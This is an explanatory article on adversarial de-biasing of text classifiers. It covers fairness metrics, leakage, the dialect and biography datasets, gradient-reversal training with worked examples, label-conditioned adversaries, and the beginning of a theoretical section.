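# Adversarial de-biasing of text classifiers, and whether its fairness gains carry over to new datasets and domains

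## The problem and the measures of bias

Adversarial de-biasing is a method for training machine-learning classifiers whose decisions and error rates should not depend on a protected attribute, such as a person's gender, race or age. The method trains the classifier together with a second network, the adversary, which predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's internal numerical representation of the text. Training pushes the classifier towards representations from which the adversary cannot predict the attribute.

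Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, observed that researchers had largely tested de-biasing methods on a handful of benchmark datasets, under a narrow set of conditions. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, add that such datasets may not represent the settings in which people deploy a classifier. A fairness gain from adversarial de-biasing on one dataset therefore doesn't show whether the gain will carry over to another. Claims about this are also easy to confuse, because "fairer" and "transfer" each have several meanings.

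### How a classifier picks up a group nobody told it about

Suppose a classifier sorts tweets into happy and sad. Some of the tweets are in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation, and the rest are in Standard American English (SAE). The classifier receives only the text, not the author's race.

The classifier has two parts. The encoder $h$ turns a tweet $x$ into a vector of a few hundred numbers, called the representation $h(x)$. The task head $c$ computes the label from the representation, so the prediction is $\hat{y} = c(h(x))$. The correct label is $y$, and the protected attribute, here the dialect, is $z$.

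Although $z$ is not an input, a classifier can infer it from the text. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, estimated that the spelling "iont" (for "I don't") is about 931 times as probable in language aligned with African American neighbourhoods as in other language. Grammar is also a clue, as in "I be tripping bruh", where "be" marks a habit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such clues redundant encodings. Because of them, "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving the attribute out, doesn't work.

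Deleting the obvious clues to gender from a text does not fully hide it. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, removed first names, pronouns and titles from online biographies and then trained a network to predict the subject's gender. The network was right 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender, and so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

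A predictable attribute does most damage when the training labels correlate with it. *Null It Out* (2020), a paper on a rival de-biasing method, shows this in a controlled experiment with tweets. The training set always held equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and of AAE and SAE tweets; only the share of AAE among the happy ones changed. As that share rose from 50% to 80%, the gap between the dialects in how often the classifier recognised a tweet's sentiment grew from 19 to 45 percentage points. Accuracy also rose, from 76% to 84%, so a developer who watched accuracy alone would have picked the most biased version. Balancing the data did not eliminate the gap, which was 19 points even when the happy tweets were split evenly between the dialects.

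Outside the laboratory, the correlation is unintentional and can come from the people who label the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports that toxicity labels in some hate-speech datasets correlate with surface markers of African American English (AAE), and that classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. It also cites evidence that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs more often rated AAE as toxic.

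Large language models still have this problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on AAE tweets and SAE versions of the same tweets, and the sentiment labels differed in 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. A language model wrote the SAE versions, so some of the disagreement could come from translations that shifted the meaning. This probably explains little of the disagreement, at least for the model Gemma-3, because its agreement rate only rose from 84.9% to 86.6% when the researchers restricted the comparison to examples that passed checks for translation drift.

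### Measures of fair decisions

Three criteria recur in this literature. Each compares groups using only the classifier's outputs, the correct labels and the group labels. Let $\hat{y}=1$ mean that the classifier labels a tweet happy.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate, whatever the correct labels are:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1)$$

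Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the classifier finds:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0, y=1) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1, y=1)$$

Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, the share of real negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0, y) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1, y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

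Real classifiers seldom meet any of these exactly, so researchers report how far off they are. The most common number is the TPR gap, the difference between the groups' true positive rates. Suppose a test set has 100 happy and 100 sad tweets in each dialect, and the classifier learned from data in which AAE tweets were mostly happy:

| | AAE | SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets labelled happy (of 100) | 90 | 58 | 32 points |
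| Sad tweets labelled happy (of 100) | 55 | 7 | 48 points |
| All tweets labelled happy (of 200) | 145 | 65 | 40 points |

The top row shows the TPR gap. The classifier finds 90 of the 100 happy tweets in one group and 58 in the other, a gap of 32 points, which violates equal opportunity. The middle row shows that it violates equalized odds by even more, and the bottom row shows that it fails demographic parity. The counts are made up, but the sizes of the gaps are realistic. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained an ordinary sentiment classifier on skewed tweets and measured a TPR gap of 31.8 points, a gap of 48.4 points on the sad tweets, and an overall accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 71.5% in the table.

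The table also shows why the TPR gap is not enough on its own to measure bias. AAE has the higher TPR only because the classifier labels nearly all AAE tweets happy, including more than half of the sad ones. Hardt and colleagues designed equal opportunity for decisions where the positive outcome is an advantage, such as a loan. Sentiment classification has no obvious advantaged outcome, and a high TPR does not benefit anyone.

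Demographic parity has a different weakness, which is that a classifier can satisfy it while being much less accurate for one group. For example, a classifier might label 90 happy and 10 sad SAE tweets as happy, along with 50 happy and 50 sad AAE tweets. Each group gets 100 positive labels out of 200, so demographic parity holds, but for AAE the classifier does no better than chance. Hardt and colleagues make this objection about loans and hiring. They also object that if the groups differ in how often the correct label is positive, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier, which equalized odds always permits.

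With more than two labels, researchers compute a TPR gap for each label and combine them as a root mean square over the $C$ labels:

$$\text{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\left(\text{TPR}_{z=1,\,y} - \text{TPR}_{z=0,\,y}\right)^2}$$

Squaring stops a gap in favour of women in one occupation from cancelling a gap in favour of men in another. Many papers report 1 − GAP as "fairness", so that higher is better.

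### Leakage

Leakage is a measurement on the representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, set out the usual procedure. Finish training the classifier, freeze the encoder, and compute $h(x)$ for many texts. Then train a fresh network, the attacker, to predict $z$ from those vectors alone, and check it on texts it did not train on:

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{att}(h(x_i)) = z_i\right]$$

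This measure is the attacker's accuracy, which should be compared with chance, or 50% for two groups of equal size. (Some tables report the distance from 50 instead, so 64.5% appears as 14.5.) When Elazar and Goldberg trained a sentiment classifier on balanced tweets, with no adversary, an attacker recovered the dialect label with 64.5% accuracy. With an 80/20 skew in the training data, its accuracy was 73.5%. They gave the attacker balanced data in both cases. Otherwise, it could have scored well by predicting sentiment from the vector and guessing the dialect that usually goes with it, even if the vector held no separate information about dialect.

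Measured leakage depends on the attacker used. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-associated from female-associated words by their vectors after de-biasing (49.3% accuracy), but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A low score from a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

A representation can leak dialect information without producing a TPR gap in the classifier's decisions, because the task head may give that information no weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed something close to this in their occupation classifier, which put weight on the word "women" even for occupations with little or no TPR gap. One can't infer either measure from the other, and the two do diverge in benchmark experiments.

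### The datasets

Most of the experiments on dialect draw on one collection of tweets, often called DIAL. Blodgett and colleagues gathered 59.2 million tweets sent by 2.8 million users from known locations in the United States in 2013. For each user, they averaged the racial makeup of the census block groups (typically 600 to 3,000 people each) where the tweets were sent. A statistical model then combined this average with the words of each tweet to estimate how closely the tweet's language aligned with African American, white, Hispanic or Asian populations.

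The "race" label in these experiments is inferred from language and location, not reported by the people who wrote the tweets. Blodgett and colleagues warn that not all African Americans speak AAE and that not all speakers of AAE are African American. The label is also somewhat circular, because the words the classifier receives helped to produce it. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that this makes the tweets an extreme case, with text unusually predictive of the attribute. A network trained directly to predict the label reached 83.9% accuracy. I'd read results on these tweets as results about dialect rather than race.

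Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets containing a clearly happy or clearly sad emoji, used the emoji as the sentiment label, and deleted it from the text. They also kept only tweets with dialect labels above 80% confidence, which left 166,000 for training. The emoji labels are noisy, and a classifier trained on the balanced data predicted only 67.4% of them correctly.

Later papers mostly use a version called Moji, with 100,000 training tweets, 8,000 for development and 8,000 for testing. Its training split is deliberately skewed: 40% happy AAE, 10% happy SAE, 10% sad AAE and 40% sad SAE. The test split has equal numbers of all four, so dialect predicts sentiment in training but not in testing. Moji therefore has a built-in distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. *KINDER* (2026) still uses the benchmark, in a more skewed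 variant with a 45/5/5/45 split.

The PAN16 dataset contains up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 Twitter users, labelled by age and gender. Annotators used the users' LinkedIn profiles, judging gender from the name and photograph and age from the birth date or the start date of a degree. Elazar and Goldberg reduced age to two groups, 18–34 and 35 and over. They removed mentions of other users from the tweets, and the task was to predict which tweets had contained one.

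Bias in Bios is the closest of the three to a decision with consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies from a public web archive, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The first sentence of each biography names the occupation, and the classifier must predict it from the remaining text. The gender skew comes from the occupations themselves and was not added artificially. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start with a pool that had a higher share of men than the profession does.

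Gender has two values in both PAN16 and Bias in Bios. In Bias in Bios it comes from the pronouns in each biography, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that this coding "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". The experiments can't measure how a classifier treats those people.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers on fair text classification use "transfer" to mean three different things. In each, the source is the dataset that supplied the de-biasing or its labels, and the target is the new dataset on which the classifier should be fair.

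When a dataset lacks protected labels, a researcher can infer them using another dataset. Suppose the target dataset is a set of biographies with no gender labels. Leteno and colleagues train a gender predictor on a source dataset that has such labels, then use its predictions to de-bias a classifier on the target. Only knowledge about gender transfers between the datasets, since the classifier still learns its task and is de-biased on the target.

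A researcher may instead take an encoder de-biased on the source data and fine-tune it on the target's texts and labels, perhaps for a different task. For example, an encoder de-biased on sentiment tweets might become the basis of a hate-speech filter. If the new labels correlate with dialect, fine-tuning can restore the dialect information that de-biasing removed.

Someone may also apply a finished classifier unchanged, as when a company installs an off-the-shelf model. The texts, the mix of groups and the link between group and label may then all differ from the source, and the differences between groups can be large. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, ran SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, on tweets from Los Angeles. Among tweets that the annotators had judged free of anger, it detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60%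 of those dense in features of African American English (AAE). The comparison rests on 875 labelled tweets, and only three annotators, all African American speakers of the dialect, judged the AAE ones. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the size of the panel is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

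## How an adversarial head is built and trained

Adversarial de-biasing takes its central mechanism, gradient reversal, from domain adaptation, which means training a model on one kind of data for use on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained an image classifier to work on two sources when only one had labels. They attached a second network that predicted which source an image came from, and trained the shared layers to make that prediction fail. In one test, a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 57.5% of digits blended into colour photographs, and 81.5% when trained with the second network attached.

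The same design becomes a de-biasing method if the second network predicts which group a person belongs to instead of which source an image came from. Edwards and Storkey made this change in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), Beutel, Chen and colleagues then studied which examples the second network should train on. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell moved the second network to the classifier's output in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). All three papers tested the method on the same census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

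Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) brought the method to text in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, partly to protect privacy. A phone might send a server a representation of a message instead of its text, but that representation could still reveal the writer's age or gender.

### The objective

The classifier that sorts tweets into happy and sad has an encoder $h$ and a task head $c$. The adversary is a third network, $adv$, which receives the encoder's output $h(x)$ for a tweet $x$ and outputs a probability for each dialect. In Elazar and Goldberg's version, the encoder is a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads the tweet word by word and outputs its final state. The task head and the adversary are small networks with one hidden layer each.

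Write $\theta_h$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_a$ for the adjustable weights of the encoder, the task head and the adversary. Training uses two losses, each averaged over a batch of tweets:

$$L_y = -\log P_c(y \mid h(x)), \qquad L_z = -\log P_{adv}(z \mid h(x))$$

$L_y$ is small when the task head gives the correct sentiment a high probability, and $L_z$ is small when the adversary gives the correct dialect a high probability. The objective combines them:

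$$\min_{\theta_h,\,\theta_c}\ \max_{\theta_a}\ \Big[\, L_y(\theta_h, \theta_c) - \lambda\, L_z(\theta_h, \theta_a) \,\Big]$$

The adversary's weights appear only in $L_z$, which has a minus sign, so maximising the expression over $\theta_a$ means minimising $L_z$. The task head's weights appear only in $L_y$. The encoder's weights appear in both terms, so minimising over them means lowering the task loss while raising the adversary's loss. The adversary weight $\lambda$ sets how much the task loss may rise in exchange for a given rise in the adversary's loss. At $\lambda = 0$, the adversary has no effect on the encoder.

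If both dialects are equally common and $h(x)$ contains nothing about dialect, the adversary does best by giving each dialect a probability of one half, which makes its loss $\log 2$, about 0.693. Pushing the loss far above that doesn't remove more information, because swapping the two outputs of an adversary that is consistently wrong about the dialect would make it a good predictor.

To protect several attributes at once, Li and colleagues give each its own adversary and its own $\lambda$, and subtract all the weighted losses. They tested this on reviews labelled with the writer's age, sex and country. Without adversaries, a network could predict the country from the representation 53.4% of the time, where chance was 20%. An adversary for country alone reduced this to 22.1%, while adversaries for all three attributes reduced it to 28.1%. The score on the main task, predicting the review's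 star rating, hardly changed. These percentages are the accuracies of the adversaries, not of new attackers trained afterwards, so they may understate how much information about country remains.

### One training step

The objective asks for a minimum over some weights and a maximum over others, whereas standard software only minimises. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer, which they placed between the encoder and the second network. It has no weights of its own, and two equations define it:

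$$R_\lambda(v) = v, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dv} = -\lambda I$$

The layer passes the vector on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. No real function has both properties, but software lets a programmer specify the two passes separately. One training step then goes as follows, where $\mu$ is the learning rate.

1. The encoder computes $h(x)$ for a batch of tweets. From the same vectors, the task head computes sentiment probabilities and the adversary computes dialect probabilities.
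2. The program compares these with the correct labels and computes $L_y$ and $L_z$.
3. The adversary's weights move to lower its own loss: $\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu\, \partial L_z / \partial \theta_a$. The task head's weights move in the same way to lower $L_y$.
4. The gradient of $L_z$ continues back through the adversary to the reversal layer, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$.
5. The encoder receives the task gradient and the reversed gradient together, and its weights move by both:

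$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_h} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial \theta_h}\right)$$

Only the minus sign in front of $\lambda$ distinguishes de-biasing from ordinary multi-task learning. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to represent dialect as clearly as possible. After training, the developer discards the adversary, so the finished classifier is the same size as an ordinary one and does not need dialect labels as input.

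Suppose the encoder has two weights. On some batch the task gradient is $(0.4, 0.1)$ and the adversary's gradient is $(0.3, -0.2)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is $(0.4 - 0.3,\ 0.1 + 0.2) = (0.1, 0.3)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move by $(-0.01, -0.03)$. The dot product of this move and the task gradient approximates the change in task loss, $0.4 \times (-0.01) + 0.1 \times (-0.03) = -0.007$. The same calculation for the adversary's loss gives $+0.003$. The step therefore improves the classifier and also hides some dialect information.

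| $\lambda$ | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.1) | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.2) | −0.012 | −0.0035 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.007 | +0.003 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.7) | +0.013 | +0.029 |

With $\lambda = 3$, the reversed gradient outweighs the task gradient, so the step makes the sentiment classifier worse. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the adversary's loss still falls because learning sentiment reveals more about dialect than the reversed gradient hides. Only values between about 0.77 and 1.7 lower the sentiment loss and raise the adversary's loss here. This range shifts as the two gradients change with every batch, so a fixed $\lambda$ can be suitable at one step and too large or too small at the next.

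This makes it hard to carry a value of $\lambda$ from one experiment to another. Li and colleagues set it to 0.001. Elazar and Goldberg tried values from 0.5 to 5, and Han and colleagues (2021) settled on about 0.8. Ganin and Lempitsky raised it gradually from 0 to 1, because an adversary that has barely trained sends back a noisy gradient:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(-10p)} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The rise is quick: $\lambda$ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway.

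Papers also differ in where they put $\lambda$. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the journal version of Ganin and Lempitsky's method, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and $\lambda$ multiplies the adversary's loss. The encoder gets the same gradient either way, but this version also scales the adversary's update by $\lambda$. Under plain gradient descent, a $\lambda$ of 0.001 would make the adversary learn a thousand times more slowly. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this effect because they rescale each gradient. Anyone copying a value of $\lambda$ from a paper needs to check which version it was used with.

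### Hidden layer or output

Most work on text attaches the adversary to the last hidden layer, just before the task head. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) give the main argument for this in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. They imagine a data owner who gives representations to other companies, which train their own classifiers on them. The owner can't control those classifiers, so the protection has to be in the representation. An adversary at the hidden layer can also detect anything that an adversary at the output could, since the task head computes the output from the hidden vector.

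An adversary on the hidden layer imposes a stricter condition than fair decisions require. Dialect information that the task head ignores doesn't affect the decisions, but the adversary still pushes the encoder to remove it, and useful information about the task may be lost with it. Beutel and colleagues suggest that this stricter condition can reduce accuracy, though they found that careful tuning of $\lambda$ gave better compromises.

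Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the classifier's output instead. The adversary receives the predicted probability, not the yes-or-no decision, because a gradient cannot pass through a hard decision. With two labels, its input is a single number, so it can be very simple. The method also works with any model trained by gradients, including plain logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. However, it gives no protection if someone later trains a new task head on the representation.

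### Zhang and colleagues' projection

The row for $\lambda = 0.5$ in the table shows a weakness of plain gradient reversal, which is that a step can make the protected attribute easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues change the update to prevent this. Write $g$ for the task gradient and $a$ for the adversary's gradient, both with respect to the classifier's weights. Their classifier descends along

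$$g - \text{proj}_a\, g - \alpha a, \qquad \text{where } \text{proj}_a\, g = \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a$$

The projection $\text{proj}_a\, g$ is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. With the numbers above, $g \cdot a = 0.10$ and $a \cdot a = 0.13$, so the projection is $(0.231, -0.154)$. Subtracting it from $g$ leaves $(0.169, 0.254)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step against this remainder lowers the task loss by 0.009 and leaves the adversary's loss unchanged, to a first approximation. The last term, $-\alpha a$, raises the adversary's loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the full step lowers the task loss by 0.004 and raises the adversary's loss by 0.0065.

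Both subtracted terms are multiples of $a$, so the rule amounts to gradient reversal with a weight that adjusts itself at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \alpha + \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}$$

The weight rises above $\alpha$ when the task gradient would make the attribute easier to predict ($g \cdot a > 0$), and falls below $\alpha$ when it would make the attribute harder to predict ($g \cdot a < 0$). The projection therefore also removes reductions in group information that the task gradient would have produced on its own. Projecting only when $g \cdot a$ is positive would keep them.

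Training was not easy even with the projection. In the census experiment, Zhang and colleagues had to increase $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ and reduce the learning rate in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

### Joint or alternating updates, and learning rates

Gradient reversal updates all three networks in one backward pass. Edwards and Storkey instead alternate, updating the adversary on one batch and the rest of the model on the next. Madras and colleagues also alternate updates.

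Training the adversary and the encoder in turns lets the developer control how good the adversary is relative to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey explain that an adversary that predicts too well gives the encoder weak gradients, and one that predicts too badly gives it uninformative ones. The weak gradients come from the loss function. For a tweet in AAE, the gradient of $L_z$ with respect to the adversary's final score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the adversary gives to AAE. This size falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the encoder gets a signal fifty times weaker when the tweet's dialect is most obvious.

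Edwards and Storkey considered skipping the adversary's turn when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's turn when that accuracy fell below one such as 60%. This sometimes improved results. Another remedy is to train the encoder to lower the adversary's loss on swapped labels, as if the AAE tweet were in SAE, instead of reversing the gradient. The gradient then has size $p$, or 0.99 for the obvious tweet. Ganin and Lempitsky tried this in their image experiments and saw no significant improvement.

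Joint updates can be simpler and faster than alternating ones. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaced a three-step alternating procedure with a single step through a gradient reversal layer. This sped up training and left one fewer setting to tune, without changing performance. It is only indirect evidence for de-biasing, since the task was labelling regions of images and the method's two classifiers compete in a different way.

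Separate learning rates offer some of the same control without alternation. Han and colleagues (2021) gave the adversary a rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the main model's. A slower adversary gives the encoder a steadier target, but it may lag behind and miss information that the encoder has started to represent differently. The training objective assumes the best possible adversary for the current encoder, which favours one that learns quickly. Elazar and Goldberg tried training the adversary for some epochs before its gradient reached the encoder, but this didn't help.

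### Which fairness criterion the adversary aims at

The standard adversary receives only $h(x)$. If even the best possible adversary can do no better than chance, $h(x)$ is statistically independent of $z$. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is computed from $h(x)$, so it is also independent of $z$, which is demographic parity. This objective doesn't enforce equal true positive rates, which the developer may want.

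The Moji tweets show why the difference matters. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets are in AAE and 80% of the sad ones are in SAE. If an ideal encoder output only the correct sentiment, the task head would always be right and would treat the dialects equally. Yet an adversary could still be right 80% of the time by predicting AAE for every happy tweet and SAE for every sad one. Its loss would be 0.500, well below the 0.693 that indicates no information about dialect. The reversed gradient would therefore push the encoder to blur the sentiment it is supposed to represent.

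Giving the adversary the true label $y$ as a second input removes this pressure. The adversary can predict dialect from $y$ alone with 80% accuracy and a loss of 0.500, so encoding sentiment in $h(x)$ does not improve its predictions. The loss falls below 0.500 only if $h(x)$ distinguishes the dialects within the happy tweets or within the sad ones. If the encoder prevents this, $h(x)$ is independent of $z$ given $y$, and predictions made from $h(x)$ satisfy equalized odds.

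Zhang and colleagues used this design on the census records, with sex as the protected attribute and the adversary at the output. Their adversary multiplies the prediction by the true label so that it can use the prediction differently for high and low earners. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap between men and women shrank from 8.3 points to 1.1 in the true positive rate and from 6.7 points to 0.5 in the false positive rate. The true positive gap shrank mostly because the classifier found fewer of the high-earning men, which equalized odds permits. The true positive rate fell from 63.3% to 56.5% for men and rose from 55.1% to 55.4% for women.

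Beutel and colleagues reach a similar goal without changing the adversary's inputs, by training it only on examples with one label. If it trains only on positive examples, the encoder has to hide group membership only among actual positives, which corresponds to equal opportunity. They give the example of a model that flags dangerous content and should not depend on topic. If the adversary trains only on harmless content, the model can still use topic-specific slurs to recognise dangerous posts. On the census data, the gap among high earners narrowed most when the adversary trained on high earners, and the same held for low earners.

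Because the adversary has its own stream of examples in this design, it needs protected labels for only some of the data. Beutel and colleagues found a clear effect with as few as 500 labelled people, 1.5% of the training set. Having equal numbers of men and women mattered more than the number of examples. Only 15% of the high earners were women, so an adversary trained on an ordinary sample of them could be right 85% of the time by always answering "man". Balanced samples gave fairer and more consistent results but made the classifier somewhat less accurate. Madras and colleagues instead balance the groups in the loss, by averaging the adversary's error within each group, or within each combination of group and label, and then adding the averages.

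### Label-conditioned adversaries on text

*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) compares several ways of giving the adversary the true label. The simplest is to append $y$ to the vector $h(x)$. This only adds a constant for each label in the adversary's first layer, so the layer uses the same directions to detect dialect in happy and sad tweets. At the other extreme, each label has its own adversary, but the adversaries cannot share what they learn.

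Their own design sits between the two. A small network $m^s$ processes every representation, a further network $m'_j$ processes only those with label $j$, and the adversary receives the sum:

$$h^a = m^s(h(x)) + m'_y(h(x))$$

They tested all of these on Moji and Bias in Bios. For the biographies, they used four groups combining gender with whether the person lived in a wealthy country. For each method, they chose the model that was fairest on the development data among those that lost no more than about 5% of accuracy. The table shows test results averaged over five runs, with fairness as 1 − GAP, in percent.

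| Adversary | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Standard | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Standard, but larger | 72.5 | 92.0 | 77.9 | 62.1 |
| Label appended | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and label-specific parts | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

On the tweets, the standard adversary closes most of the gap even though it is trained for the wrong criterion. The mismatch does less harm here than we would expect from the argument about the ideal encoder. Conditioning on the label adds two or three points of fairness. It also makes accuracy more consistent in the shared design, where the standard deviation across runs was 0.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the standard adversary.

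The results on the biographies are less clear, because the label-conditioned designs differ from the standard one by two to four points and the standard deviations are about as large. Han and colleagues (2022) prefer the shared design because it has the better average trade-off over both datasets, but separate adversaries were slightly fairer on the biographies in this comparison. Simply appending the label was worse than leaving it out. A standard adversary with more weights than the shared design did not match its fairness on either dataset, so the gain does not come from size.

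Their results also complicate the advice to balance the adversary's data. When they reweighted examples so that each group counted equally within each label, fairness fell from 95.2 to 90.4 on Moji and from 63.7 to 63.0 on the biographies. They suggest that the main model learns mostly from the larger group in each label, so an adversary trained on the same imbalance may suit it better. Beutel and colleagues used a small network and tabular census data, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

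Conditioning on the label also assumes that the label is right. If annotators have marked harmless AAE tweets as toxic, as in some hate-speech datasets, a classifier that matches every one of their labels still satisfies equalized odds, and a label-conditioned adversary does not discourage the encoder from supporting those predictions. The standard adversary does, because it penalises any link between dialect and representation. When the labels are the suspected source of the bias, demographic parity may be the better target despite its faults.

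### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Early systems such as Elazar and Goldberg's trained the whole encoder from scratch, but developers now usually start from a pretrained one. According to Leteno and colleagues, some fine-tune an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, while others take their vectors from a large generative model, as with SFR-Embedding-2_R and NV-Embed-v2, which both build on Mistral-7B. An adversary can attach to either kind of vector. Developers also classify text by prompting a generative model, but then they have to put any fairness constraint into the prompt, and Leteno and colleagues cite evidence that prompting gives limited control over fairness.

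With a pretrained encoder, the developer must decide how far back the reversed gradient goes. If the encoder's weights are frozen, the gradient reaches only a few new layers on top. The representation trained against the adversary is then the output of those new layers, and the encoder's own output vector keeps all its group information.

Freezing the encoder saves computation because the developer can compute each text's vector once and store it. In their experiments on biographies, Han and colleagues (2022) kept BERT's 110 million weights fixed and trained about one million others, so a run took a little over half an hour. That let them try 162 combinations of settings, each with five random seeds. Such a wide search is useful because nobody can predict a good value of $\lambda$ in advance.

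The drawback is that training only a few layers may not remove much dialect information. Han and colleagues (2021) put two trainable layers on top of DeepMoji, a frozen encoder pretrained to predict emojis. A linear attacker could predict dialect from the last hidden layer with 85.6% accuracy after ordinary training and 84.3% after adversarial training. The gap in true positive rate between dialects nevertheless fell from 31.8 to 13.0 points. They concluded that the pretrained model needs fine-tuning with the adversarial loss to have any chance of producing a truly unbiased representation.

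That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully support it. A trainable layer can in principle discard all information about its input by producing a constant output. The experiment also used the $\lambda$ that gave the best task accuracy rather than the lowest leakage, so the results don't show how much information these two layers could have removed.

Sometimes the pretrained model has to be frozen because its weights are not accessible. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine pretrained models, including two of OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models. OpenAI's interface returns vectors but gives no access to the weights, so training cannot update them. The data were 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography, structured facts such as education and experience, and a suitability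 score that the dataset's creators had deliberately biased by gender.

Their network passes the biography's vector through two trainable layers, joins the result to the structured facts, and passes both through two more layers. A task head then predicts the score, and an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer predicts gender. To choose $\lambda$ and the other settings, they searched for models with low error and similar score distributions for men and women. They accepted an error up to 30% higher for the original biographies, because they did not aim to match the biased scores exactly.

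Before adversarial training, a separate classifier could predict gender from the vectors of the original biographies with 97% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the pretrained model. Deleting names, pronouns and titles reduced this to between 74.5% and 80.2%, with the highest figure for the larger OpenAI model. The adversary improved fairness mainly on the original biographies, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend using it alongside the deletion of explicit gender words, not instead of it.

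## Theory: what removing group information can and cannot guarantee

If nothing can predict dialect from $h(x)$, then no classifier built on $h(x)$ can favour a dialect. This is the theoretical case for adversarial de-biasing. The guarantee is for demographic parity and may not extend to other fairness criteria. It also assumes that even the best possible adversary could not predict dialect, so it can fail if the adversary used in training was poorly trained. It can also fail on texts from a different distribution than the training data.

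### Independence and demographic parity

Start with the data used for training. Suppose the vectors $h(x)$ have the same distribution in both groups, which is what it means for $h(x)$ to be independent of $z$. Take any classifier $c$ that makes a yes-or-no decision from these vectors, and let $S$ be the set of vectors for which its answer is yes. Then

$$P(c(h(x))=1 \mid z=0) = P(h(x)\in S \mid z=0) = P(h(x)\in S \mid z=1) = P(c(h(x))=1 \mid z=1)$$

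The outer steps restate the definition of $S$, and the middle step is the assumption. The argument doesn't depend on how $c$ was trained or what task it performs, so it holds even if the developer wants to discriminate.

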